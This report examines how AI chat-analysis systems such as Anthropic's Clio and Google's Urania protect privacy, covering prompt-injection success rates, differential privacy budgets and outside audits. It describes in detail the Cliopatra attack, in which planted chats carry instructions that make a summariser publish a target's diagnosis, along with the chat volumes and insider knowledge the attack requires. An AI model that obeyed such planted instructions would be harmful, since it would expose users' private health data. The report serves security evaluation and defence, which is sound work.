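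The table shows results for two Claude models. VentureBeat reported the February figures for Opus 4.6, and the figures for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's September system card. The rows for a single attempt give the chance that it succeeds, and the other rows give the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Without injection safeguards | With them |
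|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Fable 5.1, known attacks | 1 | 0.1% | |
| Fable 5.1, known attacks | 15 | 1.0% | |
| Fable 5.1, operating a computer | 200 | 14% (2 of 14) | 14% (2 of 14) |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attacker | 200 | 78% (31 of 40) | 45% (18 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 95% (38 of 40) | 90% (36 of 40) |
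| Fable 5.1, browsing | 10 | 9% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 equals 11 out of 14. If Anthropic used the same 14 scenarios in both tests, the number broken without safeguards fell from 11 to 2 in seven months. Fable 5.1 looks almost immune in one row and almost always breakable in another. The 1.0% comes from a fixed list of 1,804 attacks that people had written for other models. The 95% comes from an attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive threat model and not a forecast of real attacks.

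The safeguards look much more effective when success is measured per attempt. They cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 57% of attempts to 13%, but it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios because one success in 200 tries was enough. The per-attempt rate is more relevant to an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes, and the per-scenario rate to one who sends many emails to Marta.

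The coding results also show one safeguard weakening another. A separate filter for cybersecurity risks sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

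The browsing result is the closest to summarising a web page, but its zero out of 110 deserves caution. Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against an older model and then reused them, so the attacks hadn't adapted to the new safeguards. Those safeguards include auto mode, which checks an assistant's actions before the assistant carries them out. The result is also compatible with a true rate of around 3%.

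Auto mode was also part of a separate test of Anthropic's coding assistant. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for that product, which began with an ordinary request to summarise a web page. The attack succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

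OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat notes that the card for GPT-5.5, from April, gives a single robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, down from 0.998 for the previous model. The failure rate therefore rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. For GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports scores of 99.99% on direct injections and 97.13% on indirect ones, which are hidden in web pages and email. The failure rate for indirect injections is therefore 2.87%, nearly 300 times the 0.01% for direct ones.

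OpenAI now also trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that revises its prompts after each reply. The company says that, as a result, GPT-5.6 Sol failed its hardest direct-injection test one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. This approach is promising, because Nasr and colleagues had argued that training works only if the attacks keep improving throughout. The sixfold gain is for direct injections, though, and the trained model needs to be tested against a different attacker because it was trained so extensively against GPT-Red.

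## Does differential privacy stop these attacks, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the published result, usually by adding random noise to counts. The limit applies however an attacker words their chats. Detectors and privacy auditors, by contrast, have to recognise an attack or a leak, and attackers can adapt to both.

Differential privacy suits group summaries but not the other two uses. A summary of a tenant's letter is supposed to depend on that letter, so a system that wrote nearly the same text without it would be useless. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) cites a method called DP-Fusion that limits only the influence of words marked as sensitive. Somebody still has to find those words first, which is the problem redaction filters already have.

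### The definition, with numbers

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. A system M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the whole process that turns chats into published summaries. Let x be the data with Marta Lind's chat and x′ the same data without it. E could be "some summary mentions an underactive thyroid", and Pr is its probability over the random noise. The number e is about 2.718. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much Marta's chat can change that probability, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) allows a tiny chance of exceeding the limit, such as 1 in 100,000. The inequality must also hold with x and x′ swapped.

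Suppose the summaries would mention an underactive thyroid 10% of the time without Marta's chat. At ε = 1, adding her chat could raise that to at most about 27%.

The table applies the limit to two attackers, ignoring δ. One thinks there is a 50% chance that Marta's chat is in the data. The other is trying to learn a diagnosis and would guess it correctly 22% of the time without any summaries, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the Cliopatra experiments.

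| ε | Largest change in odds | 50% belief can rise to | 22% success can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 51% | 23% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 60% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| 25 | 72 billion times | Near certainty | Near certainty |

Without any summaries, the second attacker fails 78% of the time. Under the swapped inequality, the summaries can reduce that failure rate by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 5 it could fall to about 0.5%, so the definition alone doesn't rule out an attacker learning almost every diagnosis, although the noise may protect people better than the definition guarantees. A random 24-character API key is much safer, because the chance of guessing one is still tiny after being multiplied by 72 billion. For a key, δ matters more. If δ is 1 in 100,000, the attacker's chance of success can't be much higher than that.

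### Why planted chats don't void the guarantee

The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of datasets that differ by one record, including a pair in which the attacker wrote every chat except Marta's. k-anonymity fails in that case because it depends on the other people in the crowd being real.

In the attack on Clio, the 49 planted chats were one short of the minimum cluster size of 50, so the cluster appeared only if another chat had joined it. Liu and colleagues add noise to the cluster size before comparing it with the threshold. With the budget they used for this step (ε = 1), a cluster of 49 would pass about 27% of the time and a cluster of 50 about 73%. That is 2.7 times as often, the largest ratio differential privacy allows at this budget. An attacker who sees the cluster can no longer be sure that it contains a fiftieth chat.

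Differential privacy protects the people in the data but doesn't make the statistics accurate. Planted chats can still distort them, for instance by making an obscure topic look popular.

### How Urania works

Urania, a system Google Research published in June 2025, applies this guarantee to summaries like Clio's. A language model describes each chat in one sentence of up to 20 words, and another model converts the sentence into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then chooses the cluster centres, adding noise so that no single chat can move them much. Each chat joins the cluster with the nearest centre, but the system never publishes which chats are in which cluster.

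Next, the system skips any cluster whose noisy size is below the threshold. An empty cluster occasionally passes by chance and gets random keywords.

For each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords for each chat in a sample, using a fixed list of about 200. Marta's chat might contribute "thyroid" and "employment", but not "Skerrow" unless that word is on the list. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to each count. The noise has to hide everything that one chat can change, so the cap of five limits how much noise is needed.

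At the strictest setting tested, the noise typically moves a count by about seven. If 40 sampled chats contributed "thyroid", that word would probably stay near the top, while the noise would hide a keyword that came only from Marta's chat. But about two of the 200 keywords on the list would get a count of 20 or more by chance, even though nobody had mentioned them. A real but less common theme would therefore be hard to tell apart from these random words.

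Finally, a language model writes the cluster's name and description from the top keywords alone. This step uses none of the privacy budget, because anything computed only from the noisy keywords can't reveal more about Marta's chat than the keywords do. This rule, known as post-processing, also covers translating the summary or posting it online.

The earlier steps do use up the budget, and their costs add up:

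total ε = ε for the centres + ε for the sizes + ε for the keyword counts

The budgets add because the changes in odds multiply. At the strictest setting, the three budgets are 2, 1 and 1, so one chat can change the odds of the combined result by a factor of at most e² × e × e = e⁴. The keyword budget counts only once, however many clusters there are, because each chat belongs to just one cluster. The team usually built the keyword list from the private chats too, with a further budget of 1, which brings the total to 5 at the strictest setting and 17 at the loosest.

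Urania blocks the route that Cliopatra used, because an instruction in a planted chat can't reach the model that writes the summary. The noise limits how much a summary can reveal about one chat, but at a large ε that limit is very loose. Knop and Liu (2025) therefore go too far when they say in a Google blog post, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data, for example through prompt injection.

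### What analysts lose

Liu and colleagues measured how differential privacy affects summary quality on a public collection of real chats. Clio's code isn't public, so they compared Urania with Simple-Clio, a simplified version of Clio with no formal privacy protection. In the table, topic coverage is the share of topics in Simple-Clio's summaries that also appear in Urania's. Similarity measures how close each Urania summary is in meaning to the nearest Simple-Clio summary. The last column shows how often a language model preferred Urania's summary of a chat.

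| Total ε | Clusters | Topic coverage | Similarity | Urania preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | | 90.7% | 0.759 | |
| 17 | About 3,700 | 72.3% | 0.750 | 62% |
| 14 | About 3,300 | 46.1% | 0.749 | 65% |
| 8 | | 27.1% | 0.748 | 69% |
| 5 | About 300 | 7.8% | 0.774 | 64% |

Most of the loss comes from the noise, and the clustering step seems to be the main cause. Writing from keywords accounts for little of it, since coverage is still 90.7% without noise. With a smaller privacy budget, the algorithm finds fewer usable cluster centres and puts many of them far from any chats. When the total budget dropped from 17 to 14, the number of summaries fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. Some kinds of conversation may therefore be disappearing much faster than others, though the team couldn't tell which.

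The high similarity scores don't show whether topics are missing. Even if Urania describes only 300 clusters, each description can closely match something in Simple-Clio's output. This is probably why the score is highest at the setting that lost the most topics.

The preference scores also call for caution, because both systems' summaries averaged below 1.4 when scored separately on a scale of 1 to 5, so the judge was choosing between two poor descriptions. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. Simple-Clio put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that human judges might notice this loss of detail more than a model does.

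A better keyword list recovers some of what the noise removes. With the same budgets for centres and counts as in the row for 14, coverage was 58.9% when a language model proposed the keywords and 51.4% with a list from public chats. Building the public list uses none of the budget, but the list will miss any topic that is new or specific to one service.

### Urania's own privacy test

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell if one sensitive chat was in the data. They ran each system 200 times on small sets of invented chats and included a particular chat about health half the time. The attacker looked for the summary closest in meaning to that chat and took a close match as a sign that the chat was present.

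The AUC here is the chance that a run with the chat gets a higher score than a run without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The attack's AUC was 0.53 against Urania, at ε = 21, and 0.58 against Simple-Clio.

This is weak evidence for the "significantly stronger protection" that Knop and Liu say it shows. With 100 runs of each kind, each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The attack also barely worked on the unprotected system, even though Cliopatra later exploited that design, so the test can't show much about whether Urania is safer.

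### Cliopatra against Urania

Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania harder by running Cliopatra against a version built to favour the attacker. This version's keyword list contained every age, gender and disease in the test chats, and it had no minimum cluster size. It published the top keywords directly instead of having a model turn them into prose. The table shows the attacker's precision, which is the share of extracted diseases that were correct.

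| System | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Urania, ε = 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
| Urania, ε = 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |

Precision falls because the noise adds diseases that nobody mentioned. Suppose half the privacy budget goes to the keyword counts and each chat can contribute five keywords. The target's disease has a true count of 1, and the other 46 diseases on the list have a count of 0. At ε = 50, an average of 0.3 of those 46 would get a noisy count of 1 or more, so the real disease usually stands out. At ε = 25, the average rises to about 3.5. At ε = 1, it is about 22, and the attacker would have almost no idea which disease was real.

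An attacker who knows five of a person's symptoms can name the disease about half the time without seeing any summaries. If the attacker here also knew five symptoms, as in the test of Clio's auditor, Urania's output at ε = 25 was about as reliable as a guess, or less. In that case, a colleague who found "thyroid" next to Marta's age could no longer treat it as confirmation.

These results are encouraging because the noise worked at a setting where the mathematical limit is practically meaningless. But they don't show that ε = 25 is safe, because another attack might make better use of the same output and the guarantee would not rule that out. Annamalai and colleagues chose such high values mainly to compare Urania with Clio's auditor, and say that real deployments don't typically use them. They also report only precision for this trial, not how often the attacker abstained, so the number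 of patients exposed is unknown.

The 100% result for Qwen at ε = 50 shows that a system can be differentially private and still reliably leak a diagnosis. The term "differentially private" therefore means little unless the publisher also states ε. A real Urania system at the same ε is probably less dangerous than the trial suggests, because a general list of 200 keywords would leave out most of the 47 diseases.

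### One person, many chats

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person. If Marta has ten chats in the data and ε is 1, the limit for all ten together is 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. ε also adds up with repeated use, so if a company publishes 12 studies of the same chats, each at ε = 1, the total for a single chat is 12.

Razeghi proposes a system, DP-SPIN, that can protect all of a person's records together. It starts with a list of concepts chosen without using the private data, such as "billing complaint", and divides a total weight of at most 1 per record among them. If the total weight of a user's records exceeds a set maximum, the system scales it down to that maximum. With a maximum of 3, Marta's ten chats would count as three, and the system would add enough noise to hide all three, so an ε of 1 would cover everything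 she wrote. But each count would need about three times as much noise, and frequent users would have less influence on the results than their share of the chats.

Razeghi also points out that a private summary can still be wrong. A model might receive noisy counts that are still accurate, then misstate which of two concepts is more common. DP-SPIN uses a separate program to check the text against the counts. The check catches the model's mistakes but not errors in the counts. A list of concepts fixed beforehand also can't reveal a topic that nobody expected.

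### Getting more detail from the same budget

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a system from the University of Virginia and Google Research, starts with the questions an analyst wants to answer, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. A model turns these questions into the columns of a table and sorts each chat into categories. The system then publishes a table of artificial rows that approximately match noisy statistics from the real table. Anyone can count the artificial rows to answer further questions without using more of the privacy budget.

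An AI agent read the output of each system and answered factual questions about the original data. On a large collection of real chats at ε = 1, the agent answered 63.0% correctly from SHIP's table and 6.0% from Urania's summaries. At ε = 10, the figures were 58.7% and 7.0%. Raising ε tenfold barely improved Urania's score, so the format of its output was probably a bigger obstacle than the noise. On a much smaller set of 10,000 artificial chats, the same increase raised Urania's score from 3.3% to 23.3%, which suggests that noise matters more when there is less data.

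Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test suits SHIP, which they designed to answer this kind of question. Urania is meant for browsing. SHIP's closest rival, the best older method that also sorts chats into categories, scored 45.3% on the real chats at ε = 1, so SHIP's lead over it is much smaller than its lead over Urania. SHIP also needs the questions beforehand, whereas Clio can find things nobody thought to ask about.

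Rare patterns remain hard to recover. SHIP prompts a model to suggest categories that the noise may have hidden, but this works only for categories a model could predict. In a test on the full sequence of topics in each conversation, SHIP failed to recover the longer sequences even at ε = 10, because each was too uncommon. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a report that reliably revealed a topic found in only one chat would expose that chat.

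### Choosing ε

By November 2026, Google was using Urania on its own customers' conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues studied how people create and edit images with Google's Gemini assistant in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). They sorted 2.1 million conversations into about 800 clusters, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero.

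That is far stricter than any setting in the earlier tests. One conversation can change the odds of any result by about 4%, and even for someone with ten conversations the limit is 0.4, or about 49%. The published clusters are fairly specific, with names such as "Generating images of people in Brazil jerseys". The amount of data probably helps, because a common theme can survive a lot of noise when clusters average up to 2,600 conversations each.

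Random sampling may explain part of the low ε. Suppose each conversation has a 1% chance of selection, and the analysis of the selected ones has an ε of 1.6. The overall guarantee is then

ε = ln(1 + 0.01 × (e^1.6 − 1)) ≈ 0.04

The lower figure applies only if the attacker doesn't know whether the sample includes Marta's chat; if the attacker does know, the limit is 1.6. Tucker-Ray and colleagues say they sampled conversations this way but don't give the selection rate. They also don't show how they divided the budget among the clusters, feature ratings and country tables, so readers can't check the total.

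There is no agreed safe value of ε. A publisher has to decide how much an attacker's odds may improve, which should depend on how sensitive the chats are and how easily someone could guess the secret. Two systems' ε values are comparable only if both systems protect the same unit, such as a conversation or a person, and treat sampling in the same way.

The differential privacy guarantee covers only what Google publishes. Google still holds the original conversations, and its models still process them. The privacy rules also stopped the researchers from checking the models' classifications against individual conversations, so they treat their results as approximate.

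## Do outside privacy audits settle whether published summaries are safe?

Anthropic Insights has no ε, so nobody can calculate a limit on what its published summaries reveal about one person. The evidence that they are safe comes from tests. Anthropic ran the first tests itself in 2024. In 2026, before publishing a set of summaries, it asked an outside team to try to re-identify people from them.

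### Anthropic's own tests

When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 5,000 conversations, its privacy auditor found private details in about 10% of the original chats, 1.5% of the facets (about 75) and none of the finished summaries.

The clean result at the end may rest on very few summaries. In estimating Clio's running costs, the paper assumes clusters of 100 conversations. At that size, 5,000 conversations would produce only 50 summaries, and finding no leaks in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. (A list of the paper's experiments gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which would mean about 250 summaries and a limit of about 1.2%.)

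The 1.5% is also close to the auditor's error rate of about 2%. Most of those 75 could be false alarms if the auditor wrongly flags one or two harmless facets in every hundred, but the true share is higher if it tends to miss private details instead. Anthropic measured that error rate on deliberately hard descriptions, so the auditor may make fewer errors on ordinary text.

None of these figures comes from a test with an attacker, and the same auditor later passed every leak that the Cliopatra attack produced. Ted points out that cryptographers wouldn't take a new protocol seriously without a clear account of the attackers it can withstand, and argues that privacy systems should meet the same standard. Ted also objects that the Clio paper presents the design as private in itself, when part of the protection might come from keeping the output private. But Anthropic publishes some of the output.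 It had released datasets made with the system before it put the results of three outside studies online in August 2026.

### The August release

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes three studies by outside groups. A Stanford lab studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford lab examined how they feel while using it, and METR looked at how much time coding assistants save. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and only from people who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Anthropic left out its business customers.

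The researchers wrote the questions, but Anthropic ran the system and never showed them a conversation. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and then Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions.

Anthropic's staff also read every cluster description before handing over the results. They changed or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Anthropic says it did this because some clusters described how users had got around Claude's safeguards, so the percentages don't show how many privacy problems the reviewers found, if any.

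### What the auditors could test

Anthropic gave the results to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with a threat model, a document that sets out which attackers a system should withstand and what counts as a successful attack. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request, to try to re-identify users or break the threat model in another way. Under the threat model, an attacker can use the published data, a full description of the method and anything else a member of the public could reasonably obtain.

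The team re-identified nobody and found no breach. It did link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording was partly repeated in the cluster's description. Many unrelated people had used the tool. Anthropic doesn't count the link as a privacy harm because it doesn't reveal who they were. But the link shows that distinctive wording from real chats can survive both extraction and summarising, even though the models are instructed to generalise.

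A lack of skill is unlikely to explain the clean result. The AI Security and Privacy Lab (2025) reports on its news page that its members have found errors in Google's privacy guarantees for data on 300 million Maps users and weaknesses in the noise Apple adds to iPhone data. Annamalai, Cliopatra's lead author, co-authored the Apple study.

An earlier Anthropic release did much worse. The company had published interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used a language model with web search to match the projects in these transcripts to published research. The model often found the right paper, which narrowed down who the scientist was and sometimes identified them. Each of those transcripts was about one person, whereas a group summary contains much less detail that someone could search for. The Imperial result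 is good evidence that strangers can't easily trace ordinary clusters in the August release back to people.

The audit provides no evidence about planted conversations. The auditors received finished summaries of chats that people had written months earlier, so they couldn't add their own. They could have attacked a copy of the system instead, as Annamalai and colleagues did, and cost wouldn't have prevented this. According to the Clio paper, processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. A hundred runs on 1,000 conversations each, roughly the scale of Cliopatra's main test, would therefore have cost about $50 at 2024 prices. The audit didn't cover planting because of what Anthropic asked the team to examine.

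Anthropic has also updated the threat model since the audit, so the published version isn't exactly the one the auditors worked from.

### The motivated intruder

Anthropic based its attacker on a test from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the motivated intruder searches public sources and may also question people who know the target, or advertise for them to come forward. The ICO's examples of intruders include journalists, stalkers and estranged partners. It tells publishers to assume stronger intruders when the data is more valuable.

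Anthropic's version is tougher in some ways, because its attacker knows how the whole system works and has the most capable AI models. But it limits the attacker's background knowledge to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain, which makes it weaker in another way. The ICO also asks publishers to consider the intruder's relationship with the target, and gives the example of an employee who recognises a colleague in a statistic about sick leave. Marta Lind's colleague, who works beside her, knows that her fingers go numb, and no web search would reveal that.

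The ICO expects publishers to guard against acquaintances only when there is a reasonable basis for concern, and it doesn't count a lucky guess as a disclosure. Its guidance is under review because of a 2025 change in the law.

### Isolation, linkage and inference

To decide whether its data is anonymous, Anthropic uses three tests from *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. The examples here are Marta's.

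| Test | The data passes if | A summary could fail by |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details in it belongs to just one person | Describing a 61-year-old who pilots the Skerrow ferry |
| No linkage | Nobody can match it to information about the same person elsewhere | Letting a reader match that pilot to a staff page |
| No inference | Nobody can use it to reach a specific, meaningful conclusion about one person | Letting a colleague learn Marta's diagnosis |

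Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. If it fails one, the publisher has to investigate further, because one failure may not be enough to identify anyone.

Totals can fail the inference test too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers and that the five on one team earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

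The EDPB suggests checking whether a conclusion came from someone's data by producing the output again without that person's records. If Marta's colleague could draw the same conclusion from the second version, the conclusion came from general knowledge. Differential privacy makes the same comparison but sets a numerical limit on how much difference is allowed. A summary attacked by Cliopatra would clearly fail the EDPB's test, because the diagnosis appears only when the target's chat is in the data.

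The EDPB also counts an attack as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker can tell that the answer is right. Guessing every employee's salary and getting one right, without knowing which, wouldn't count. Cliopatra's attacker usually knows when an answer is right, because they abstain when the summaries give no clear answer.

Whether the law would treat the published summaries as anonymous therefore depends mainly on how likely anyone is to plant chats. The EDPB lets publishers disregard methods that take disproportionate time, money and labour, which is close to Anthropic's argument. But it warns them not to assume attackers lack motivation. It lists friends, colleagues and rogue employees among the possible attackers and expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. A promise in a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so Anthropic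 couldn't rely only on its agreements with researchers.

These guidelines are a draft. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public consultation ran until 30 October.

### The dispute over planted chats

Anthropic accepts that planting is possible but calls it "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling chats or what its question was, because Anthropic publishes both only afterwards. The planted chats would also have to be picked in the random sample, end up together in a cluster above the minimum size, and get past the auditor and the staff who read the descriptions. Anthropic says a dishonest researcher could influence only the design of a study, which its staff review and test on WildChat first.

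Annamalai and colleagues don't think the audit or the threat model rules out their attack. Outside researchers know a study's design in advance and may mention it to others. Some of those people might want to learn about a particular user, and they could plant chats and then read the published results. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Anthropic's case then depends on how hard it is to send enough chats, possibly millions, and that Anthropic's own reports describe networks of fake accounts operating at great scale. They also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems practical today.

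Anthropic understates what an attacker could gain. It describes someone who goes to all this trouble "to move a handful of abstracted cluster labels". In Cliopatra, the planted chats contain instructions that make the summariser publish someone's diagnosis, and the threat model doesn't discuss such instructions. An estranged partner in a custody case might value a diagnosis highly.

Its account of the effort an attack would take is much stronger, mostly because of sampling. Suppose a study sampled 250,000 of the 250 million conversations that took place while it was collecting data. (Anthropic doesn't give the real total.) Marta's single chat would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. If a cluster needs at least 50 chats, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get the other 49 into the sample.

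The result depends heavily on which conversations the study draws from, and Clio can filter conversations before analysing them. If a study covers only health, and 5% of the 250 million conversations are on that topic, the same sample of 250,000 comes from 12.5 million and includes one conversation in 50. The table also shows the effect of a larger minimum cluster size.

| Conversations sampled from | Minimum cluster size | Chance that Marta's chat is included | Planted chats to send |
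|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 million | 50 | 0.1% | 49,000 |
| 12.5 million about health | 50 | 2% | 2,450 |
| All 250 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 999,000 |
| 12.5 million about health | 1,000 | 2% | 49,950 |

A patient person with some software could send 2,450 chats, but the attack on Marta would still fail at least 98% of the time because her chat wouldn't be in the sample.

Sampling does less to protect users as a group. In earlier research on individual records, the Imperial lab found that sampling doesn't reduce the risk of re-identification. That finding doesn't apply directly to group summaries, but people in a sample still aren't protected by most others being left out. Suppose an attacker knows a few facts about many people and would accept anyone's diagnosis. In the health study, one target in 50 would be in the sample. If the attack then worked on 2% of those, as it did with Claude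 in Cliopatra's largest test, the attacker would need about 2,500 targets and six million planted chats to confirm one diagnosis. Without the health filter, the attacker would need about 2.5 billion planted chats.

Both totals are rough because they depend on Cliopatra's 2% holding in a larger and more specialised sample, and they do not account for the chance that too few planted chats are selected.

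### What an insider would add

An attacker who knew a study's design could plant far fewer chats. If the study sampled a single week and the attacker didn't know which one, they would have to plant 49,000 chats every week of the year, or about 2.5 million in total. An attacker who knew the week, perhaps because they were acquainted with one of the researchers, would need only 49,000.

The dates may not be hard to guess either. METR wanted to compare usage before and after a new Claude model, so Anthropic chose dates on either side of a release. Anyone who knew about the plan could have started planting when the new model came out.

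Knowing the question also helps an attacker. Cliopatra mostly attacked facets that state what the user asked for, where a diagnosis is likely to appear. A question about the user's mood, which the Oxford lab might ask, would probably produce facets without a diagnosis. An insider could choose a suitable study or, with more difficulty, help design one.

Annamalai and colleagues are right that the audit left out a realistic kind of attacker, an insider. Their reply shows how an insider would get past Anthropic's secrecy about dates and questions. But an insider still can't make the system include Marta's chat in its sample.

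Anthropic says in its appendix that its current prompts are substantially the same as the ones it published in 2024, so the researchers' copy is a better guide to the live system than it might have been. But Anthropic also now merges some clusters that are too small to publish, which could weaken the laboratory attack. In Cliopatra, a group of 49 planted chats was published only if the target's chat joined it, so its appearance was a useful sign that the chat was there. If Anthropic merged those 49 with another small cluster, the result could appear without Marta's chat in it. The attacker would then have to rely on the text of the summary alone.

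For the August release, Anthropic is probably right that planting wasn't worth the trouble. Its studies used broad samples, and an attacker would have had to act in the spring, before the company announced the programme. The argument would be much weaker for a study that covered a sensitive subject, sampled a large share of the relevant chats and had a design many people knew beforehand.

### Promised changes

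In response to the open-source finding, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, reduce distinctive wording in the descriptions, and run the Imperial team's linking method on future releases.

A higher minimum would also help against planting, as the table shows, but it wouldn't separate the attacker's chats from the target's. In tests with Claude on a sample of 100,000 chats, Annamalai and colleagues found that the planted chats shared a cluster with 5% of the targets when they planted 49 chats, and with 9% when they planted 1,000. Most of the protection would come from the summariser's small sample of facets.

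Anthropic had also responded when the researchers reported the attack privately. It acknowledged the overall risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. It said it was considering restricting access to the system and improving the filters for sensitive content in both the facets and the summaries. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures will be enough, because filters miss some sensitive content and attackers can disguise what they extract.

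Anthropic has continued to publish results in the meantime. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on another 250,000 conversations, all from one recent week. If the spring studies each covered four weeks and traffic was steady, a conversation from that week was four times as likely to be sampled as one from the spring. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, which would be five if the figure comes directly from the sample. That count alone identifies nobody, but a written description of the five requests could.

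As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic's page about the pilot had no update on the promised changes and no reply to the criticism of its audit.
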